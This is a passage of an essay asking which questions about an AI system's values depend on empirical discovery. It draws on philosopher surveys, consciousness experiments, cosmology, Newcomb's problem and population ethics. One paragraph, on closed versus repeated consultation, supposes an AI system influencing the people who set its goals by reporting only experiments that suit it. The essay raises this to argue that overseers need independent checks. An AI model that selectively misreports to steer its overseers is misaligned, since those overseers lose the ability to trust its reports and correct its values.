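Le Verrier had correctly predicted the position of Neptune in 1846 from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so he suggested that an unseen planet was also pulling on Mercury. Others proposed a tiny change to Newton's law of gravity. Astronomers could calculate how heavy the planet or how large the change would have to be, but they could not calculate which explanation was correct. Both turned out to be wrong. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds without another planet, but astronomers in 1859 could not have simulated that theory because nobody had thought of it yet.

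Simulating people has the same limits. A model of villagers who share water fairly shows what would happen if real villagers behaved that way. An exact copy of a real person could teach us something new about that person, but only because someone had already collected enough data to make the copy exact. If AI systems can do philosophy as quickly as some people now claim, they could run many more simulations, but they would still have to choose the laws for each one.

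### What philosophers believe

If relativity, neuroscience and evolutionary biology had settled philosophical questions, we might expect most philosophers to agree on the answers. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers' opinions in 2009 and 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. In 2009 they received answers from 931 philosophers in 99 departments. In 2020 they invited a much larger group and 1,785 people completed the survey, but to compare the results with 2009 they used only the 648 who worked in 100 similar departments. They also compared the answers of people who took part both times.

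The survey's question on time was about the A-theory and the B-theory. According to the A-theory, there is an objective fact about which time is present. According to the B-theory, events are only earlier than, later than or simultaneous with one another, and no time is objectively present. Presentists are usually A-theorists, and eternalists are usually B-theorists. The table gives the percentage of all respondents who accepted only that view or leaned towards it.

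| View | Similar departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-theory | 15.5 | 13.9 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| B-theory | 26.3 | 28.4 | 30.3 | 27.0 |
| Compatibilism | 59.1 | 62.8 | 60.8 | 62.0 |
| Libertarianism | 13.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| No free will | 12.2 | 10.0 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7 | 25.8 | 30.6 | 27.6 |

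More than half of the philosophers in both years skipped the question about time, said they didn't know enough about it or gave some other answer. In 2020, a century after Einstein's work on relativity, Bourget and Chalmers also asked directly which times exist. Eternalism was the most popular view, chosen by 40% of those who felt able to answer, but 18% still chose presentism and 17% the growing block. If we leave out other answers, 65% of specialists in metaphysics chose eternalism, compared with 46% of other philosophers.

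PhilPapers' *Free will* shows that compatibilists had a clear majority both times. They can accept Libet's results, so his experiment gives them little reason to change their minds. Libertarians were rare except among religious philosophers. Of the philosophers who took a definite side on both God and free will in 2020, 53% of those who believed in God were libertarians, compared with 11% of those who didn't. By specialty, 58% of philosophers of religion were libertarians, compared with 17% of others. Belief in this kind of free will therefore seems more closely connected with views about God than with anything neuroscientists have measured, though the survey can't show which belief came first.

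Moral realism became slightly more popular after Street and Joyce published their arguments. Specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, did not differ significantly from other philosophers on whether moral realism is true. But 39% of specialists held that moral truths are not part of the natural world, compared with 28% of other philosophers. Street's argument particularly threatens that view. Her own view, constructivism, was less popular among specialists (18%) than among others (25%).

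These figures are weak evidence about why anyone changed their mind. All three discoveries, and even the main debunking arguments, came before 2009, and nobody ran a comparable survey in 1900. Bourget and Chalmers didn't ask philosophers why they held their views. The number who deny free will fell, as we might expect if the accumulator model of 2012 had reassured people, but the two may be unrelated. PhilPapers also calculates a "swing" for each answer, which adjusts for rises or falls across all the answers to a question. By that measure, compatibilism gained 3.5 points between the two sets of departments.

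Chance alone could easily have produced every difference between the two sets of departments in the table, even if the respondents had been random samples. They weren't, since only 27% of the philosophers in the 2020 comparison group took part. The profession may also have changed, because a smaller share of respondents specialized in the philosophy of physical science, whose specialists are most likely to know relativity well. The B-theory became more popular in the departments but less popular among the people who answered twice.

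The answers also depended on the order of the questions. The 2020 survey showed philosophers the trolley and footbridge cases in random order. Among those who gave a definite answer, 89% would divert the trolley in one order and 78% in the other. That difference is about three times as large as any change between departments in the table.

None of the three positions on philosophical method has won general agreement either. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 73% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the existence of a priori knowledge, which Quine doubted. But 60% counted empirical work among the most useful or important methods, and 50% said the same of appeals to intuition. PhilPapers describes this survey as its most recent, so these opinions predate the latest experiments on the readiness potential and on how well people know their own reasons.

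## Which questions about an AI system's values depend on new observations?

People who design an AI system need to know which missing facts could change what the system ought to value, and whether it could take account of those facts if someone discovered them later. These questions are narrower than how much of philosophy depends on observation, which philosophers may never agree on.

### An experiment as an answer

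Christiano's reply on Arbital to the worry about missing facts assumes a machine that consults a person's considered judgment whenever it needs to know what to do. If the right action depends on something nobody knows, the considered answer may be to run an experiment. Even if he had defined considered judgment to include the result of every possible experiment, the machine would still need to run the experiments to get those results before it could act on them.

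Suppose Hugh's village could sell crayfish to a restaurant that boils them alive. Hugh thinks the sale would be worth 10 points if crayfish feel nothing and −50 if they feel pain, and he thinks there is a 20% chance that they feel pain. The expected value of selling is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so without more information he should refuse. If the machine could first find out whether crayfish feel pain, the village would sell only if they don't, and the expected value would be 0.8 × 10 = 8. So the experiment is worth up to 8 points, but only if whoever decides about the sale sees the result first.

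If the machine consults Hugh only once, to fix its values for good, he can't wait for the result. He could still give a conditional answer, such as "don't hurt animals that can feel pain", and leave the machine to investigate crayfish. That works if he thinks of the relevant fact and can describe it well enough for the machine to recognize it later. Pain is hard to describe that well. The seventeenth-century French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche thought that animals had no souls and therefore cried without feeling pain. If Hugh had written this view into his definition of pain, the machine could have run every experiment in modern biology without finding a reason to spare the crayfish.

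Christiano's 2012 proposal for indirect normativity relies on a single consultation, in which a simulated person reflects and then settles on a goal. One objection is that nobody can write a self-contained description of the world, or of what people value in it, so the solution has to include making observations. A defender can answer that the simulated person could choose any goal, including "keep learning about the world and ask living people again". But to choose that goal, the person would have to suspect that they were missing something. People who reflected in 1800, for example, are unlikely to have told a machine to check whether the whole universe shares one present.

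Keeping the reflection closed also has an advantage, because an AI system that can send information to the people who set its goal might influence them to choose one that is easy to achieve. If selling the crayfish were convenient for the system, it could report only the experiments that suggest they feel nothing. A simulated person who receives no messages from the system can't be influenced this way. People who are consulted repeatedly therefore need an independent way to check what the system reports. If they are consulted only once, their first answer has to be right.

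Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, cryptocurrency and AI safety, has argued for postponing final answers. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that the priority for now is to protect what he calls "normative option value". He means that people should keep as many resources as possible available for whatever turns out to be the best use of them. Fixing a system's values after one consultation gives up that option, unless the values allow for revision.

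AI developers keep revising their systems' values. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to approach moral questions with the humility appropriate to open empirical ones, rather than adopt a fixed ethical framework. It also expected to revise the document and thought parts of it might look badly wrong in retrospect. But Anthropic wanted Claude to keep behaving conventionally even if its reasoning reached unusual conclusions, so Claude may explore a new ethical view without being free to act on it. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, several times since 2024. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses and changed some of the rules as a result. These arrangements work only as long as the companies are able and willing to change their systems.

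### Reasoning faster than experimenters

New observations matter little here if most questions about values can be answered without them. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophy is mostly a priori and could therefore progress quickly. Even with very large numbers of capable AI systems, many scientists will still have to wait for cells to grow or telescopes to collect light, whereas philosophers need no laboratory. The blogger estimates a probability of about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

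Dai accepts part of this. He finds it plausible that AI could speed up philosophy and strategic thinking more than science and technology, because progress in the first two doesn't have to wait for experimental results. But he also thinks AI could be unusually bad at philosophy, because developers train AI systems on huge amounts of data or with fast, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy has neither. AI systems might even slow philosophy down if they became better at producing plausible arguments and persuading people than at finding the truth.

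Mathematics shows how much difference feedback makes. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. It had learned by attempting millions of problems in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. By 2026 AI systems were proving results in research mathematics. Nobody has to observe the world to check such a proof, so reasoning alone can produce a great deal of new knowledge.

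Computers can check some philosophical arguments too. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo put Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God into a form that a computer could process. The software confirmed that the conclusion follows from a later version of Gödel's assumptions. It also found a contradiction in his original assumptions that people had overlooked for decades. But it couldn't determine whether the consistent version's assumptions are true. One of them is that necessary existence is a "positive" property, and showing that the argument is valid won't persuade people who doubt this.

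Without such a check, Dai notes, philosophers face a tree of arguments, counterarguments and further replies that grows exponentially. If every argument has three serious replies, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, arguments at the twentieth level. AI systems could write out far more of the tree than people can, but nobody knows how much of it they would need to settle a question. Philosophers who have read the same arguments already reach different conclusions. Philosophical arguments also have no definite end point like the checkmate or draw that ends every line of play in chess.

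Bentham's Bulldog suggests a way around the lack of feedback. People can often recognize better philosophy than they can produce, so human philosophers could select AI systems somewhat better than themselves, and those systems could select the next generation. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this might produce an excellent Kantian and an excellent utilitarian who never agree. On a later podcast, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that such repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to.

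The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and physics problems, and then trust those systems on philosophical questions. This plan deals directly with Dai's complaint, but it depends on observations, since someone has to wait to see which forecasts come true. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that good reasoning may not be enough in ethics, where a system with the wrong initial intuitions might only become more consistent, which is what Street thinks happens to people.

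Even if philosophy is mostly a priori, the exceptions could be important. For example, physicists changed the debate between the A-theory and the B-theory of time in 1905, and the post lists that debate among the questions whose answers don't depend on human attitudes. It is more useful to ask what evidence could change the answer to each question about values than to ask whether philosophy as a whole is a priori.

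### Which beings can suffer

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Many philosophers think any being that can suffer has moral status, so an AI system's values should depend partly on which animals and computers can suffer.

Theories of consciousness differ on whether computers could be conscious. According to the global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes at once, and a suitable program might do the same. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another. Its supporters calculate that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, even when perfectly simulating a brain. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to worry about the welfare of a chatbot on present hardware.

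In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of integrated information theory and the workspace theory. Supporters of both had agreed on the predictions in advance. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people while showing them pictures of faces, objects and letters for between half a second and a second and a half. If integrated information theory is correct, areas at the back of the brain should stay active and synchronized for as long as a picture is in view. If the workspace theory is correct, the prefrontal cortex should show a burst of activity when the picture appears and another when it disappears.

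Neither theory did well. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, but the researchers didn't find the predicted lasting synchronization. The prefrontal cortex carried information about what kind of thing people were seeing, but not about details such as which way a face was turned, and it generally didn't show the predicted burst when the picture disappeared.

A clear win for either side would not have settled whether an AI system can be conscious. The workspace theory could have one version on which any broadcasting system is conscious and another on which only a system made of living neurons is. Both would predict the same results for every experiment on human beings, but they would differ on whether an AI system with a workspace is conscious. Choosing between them would require a philosophical argument about whether the material matters, or a very different kind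 of evidence.

Language models can report experiences as people do, but they learn from text by people who describe their feelings, so they would probably produce such reports whether or not they felt anything. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a model's reports about itself depend on what is happening inside it. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

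Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the ones on choice blindness. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually called it an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it more often said the word was intentional and gave a reason for choosing it. This suggests that its answer depended partly on a record of its earlier activity, not only on the text. This is some evidence of self-monitoring, but a system could monitor itself without feeling anything.

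The evidence about animals is better because their nervous systems and evolutionary history are closer to ours. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave shells of a kind they liked less, so they apparently weren't just reacting by reflex. In 2021 Jonathan Birch and colleagues reviewed more than 300 studies for the British government, which then extended its animal welfare law to cover crabs, lobsters and octopuses. Lawmakers already believed that suffering matters, and the review persuaded them that these animals can suffer.

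Sceptics reply that a few lines of computer code can weigh a shock against the quality of a shell. Some also think that no experiment could bridge the gap between behaviour and feeling. That may be true, but people face the same gap with one another and still learn from evidence which patients are in pain.

Other philosophers deny that moral status requires consciousness. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI agents may have well-being because they have beliefs and desires, whether or not they are conscious. If they are right, the experiments on faces and letters are largely irrelevant, and developers should study how AI agents pursue their goals.

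Consciousness might also affect who can answer moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if a system that can't feel pain can't fully understand why pain is bad, people should create conscious AI systems to do the moral thinking. To do that, they would first need to know which systems are conscious.

### What people value

Developers who want an AI system to act on people's values need to find out what those values are. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed experiments on debate in which people take the place of the AI systems. These would show how well people judge arguments, but researchers also need to study what people value.

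Edmond Awad and colleagues published one of the largest studies in 2018. Visitors to a website, from 233 countries and territories, made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Most people preferred to spare the young, but this preference was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries. The visitors were volunteers, not a random sample, so the exact figures mean little. Still, someone who reflected alone on the duty to spare the young might never have guessed how much other people's views differ.

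Surveys can also mislead. Dai saw survey results that seemed to imply that a quarter of people in China thought at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal unbearable pain, with similar figures for three other countries. He suspected that the results were mixed up or many people had answered at random. After learning how the researchers had filtered the answers, he still thought the Chinese data might contain more careless responses. To find out what people think, someone would have to ask them again, perhaps more carefully.

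Even if an AI system should follow the values people would have after reflection, rather than the ones they have now, how people's minds change is also a matter of fact. In 2019 James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss politics in small groups. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to come legally fell from 79% before the event to 40% after it. The participants also read briefing papers and questioned experts, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from discussion alone. Because HCH is made up of copies of Hugh, it could show how they change their minds but not how a Republican from Texas would after talking to a Democrat from Maine.

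A moral realist can say that all this is irrelevant to what is right, since most people may be wrong. Dai is pessimistic about collective reflection because he thinks most people lack the mental capacity or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He also thinks morality is largely a competition for status, which people are unwilling to admit because admitting it would lower their status. If he is right, people's stated values may be a poor guide to their real ones, and researchers would have to observe what people do as well as ask them what they value.

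### What makes a life go well

An AI system would need an account of whose interests matter and also of what those interests are. Hedonists think a person's life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well if the person gets what they want. Others think certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

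In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues showed that people can desire the less pleasant of two experiences. In one trial, 32 men held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly warmer but remained unpleasant. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 22 of the 32 men chose to repeat the longer one.

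An assistant that gave these men what they asked for would cause them more pain. The experiment shows that people can be wrong about how much something hurt, which a hedonist and a desire theorist can both accept. It leaves open whether the assistant should serve the person who feels the pain or the person who remembers it. A desire theorist might say that the men would have chosen the shorter trial if they had known how the two compared, but researchers could test that too.

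Other experiments provide undermining evidence. Robert Nozick argued against hedonism in 1974 by imagining a machine that gives people any experiences they like. Most readers would not want to spend their lives connected to it, which suggests that they value more than experience. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by telling students to imagine that their present lives were the product of such a machine. He then asked whether they would disconnect. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay connected. If people simply valued reality over illusion, far fewer should have stayed.

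De Brigard suggested that people prefer whatever they are used to. Nozick's defenders can answer that someone may stay connected out of loyalty to friends in their present life, even imaginary ones, which isn't a hedonist's reason. Hugh's copies could compare their answers to the two versions, but they would learn only what Hugh prefers, and he may be more attached to his present life than most people.

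### Infinite universes

According to many moral theories, people should bring about as much good as possible. Bostrom explained in *Infinite Ethics* that these theories have a problem if the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many people. If there are infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, adding one more good life doesn't change the total.

Comparing worlds person by person doesn't help. Suppose infinitely many people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world C, everyone with an even number has a good life, and everyone else has a neutral one. World D is the same except that only people whose numbers are multiples of four have good lives. C seems better, because nobody is worse off in C than in D and infinitely many people are better off. But each world contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many neutral ones, so rearranging who has which life could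 turn C into D. If it doesn't matter who has which life, the two worlds are equally good.

We can discover this contradiction without observations, but cosmologists can help establish whether it describes our situation. Space is finite if it curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere, and infinite in the simplest models where it is flat. In 2018 the Planck satellite team combined the satellite's measurements with galaxy surveys and found that space is flat to within about 0.2%. Space could still curve back on itself by slightly less than they could detect. It would then be finite, but with several hundred times the volume of the part we can observe.

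Better measurements might show that space is curved and finite, but they could never show that its curvature is exactly zero. Even flat space could be finite if it joined up with itself, as in a video game where a spaceship leaves one side of the screen and comes back on the other. Bentham's Bulldog cites the continued existence of stars beyond the visible universe as something people know but can't check. That seems right for the nearest of those stars, but it is much less clear that the stars extend infinitely far.

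Some philosophers hope to avoid the problem by counting only the difference that an action makes. How far that difference can reach depends on cosmology. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model implies, a ship that left today could never reach a galaxy more than about 17 billion light years away. In 2025 the DESI survey of galaxies found signs that the dark energy behind this acceleration may be weakening, in which case people might be able to affect more of the universe.

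The opposing argument is that no measurement could justify ignoring infinite outcomes. An action with even a one-in-a-billion chance of infinitely good effects has infinite expected value, since a billionth of infinity is still infinite. Only complete certainty that the universe is finite would remove the problem, and observation can't provide that. People would do better to look for a theory that can handle infinite cases than to wait for cosmologists to rule them out.

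### Choices and populations

Bentham's Bulldog uses Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969, as the main example of a question that needs no experiments. A clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor that is right with probability p put the million in the closed box only if it predicted you would take that box alone.

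Evidential decision theorists choose the action that would be the best news. The expected values are:

- Taking only the closed box: 1,000,000p
- Taking both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p)

Taking only the closed box is better if p is greater than 0.5005. Causal decision theorists answer that your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so you should always take both and gain an extra $1,000. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

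Running Newcomb's problem as an experiment wouldn't settle the argument over whether to take one box or both. Both sides already agree that with a good predictor, people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Causal decision theorists say that the predictor rewards irrational people. We would need observations to learn how accurate the predictor is, but each theory already gives an answer for every possible accuracy.

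Observations might still affect how much weight the dispute deserves. People rarely meet accurate predictors, but an AI system may often deal with copies of itself, or with people who have tested exactly how it behaves. If such situations turned out to be common and following causal decision theory in them led to disaster, some people would probably reconsider the theory. A causal theorist could reply that a theory of rational choice isn't refuted by an environment where rational choices have bad results, and that people should instead build AI systems that keep their agreements.

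Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, seems to depend just as little on observation. Parfit developed its best-known puzzle.

1. Start with 10 billion people whose well-being is 100, on a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it.
2. Add another 10 billion people with well-being of 40, without affecting anyone else. This doesn't seem to make the world worse, since their lives are good.
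3. Now give all 20 billion people a well-being of 75. The average rises from 70 to 75 and the inequality disappears, so this seems to be an improvement.
4. So 20 billion people at 75 seem to be better than 10 billion at 100.

Each further round doubles the population and reduces everyone's well-being by a quarter. After 16 rounds there are about 655 trillion people with a well-being of 1, whose lives are barely worth living. The Repugnant Conclusion is Parfit's name for the claim that such a world would be better than the first one.

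Psychologists have found a possible reason to distrust the feeling that this is repugnant. In 1992 William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people can barely distinguish these numbers, their reaction to 655 trillion lives may be worthless. Bentham's Bulldog expects that advanced AI systems won't make this kind of error.

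Facts about ordinary lives could also matter. The philosophers Jesper Ryberg and Torbjörn Tännsjö have suggested that many people in comfortable countries have lives not far above the neutral level, if we count all their boredom, worry and illness. If so, the enormous population would resemble people we know, and the conclusion might not be so repugnant. Researchers could test part of this by asking people at random moments how they feel, but someone would still have to decide which feelings make a life worth living.

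People who reject the conclusion can also object to one of the steps without imagining any large number. Some deny that "better than" must carry over from one round to the next, and others think that adding people with lower well-being can make a world worse. In 2000 the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy a certain set of conditions, each of which most people find compelling. An experiment might give people a reason to distrust one of the conditions, but it couldn't make the set consistent.
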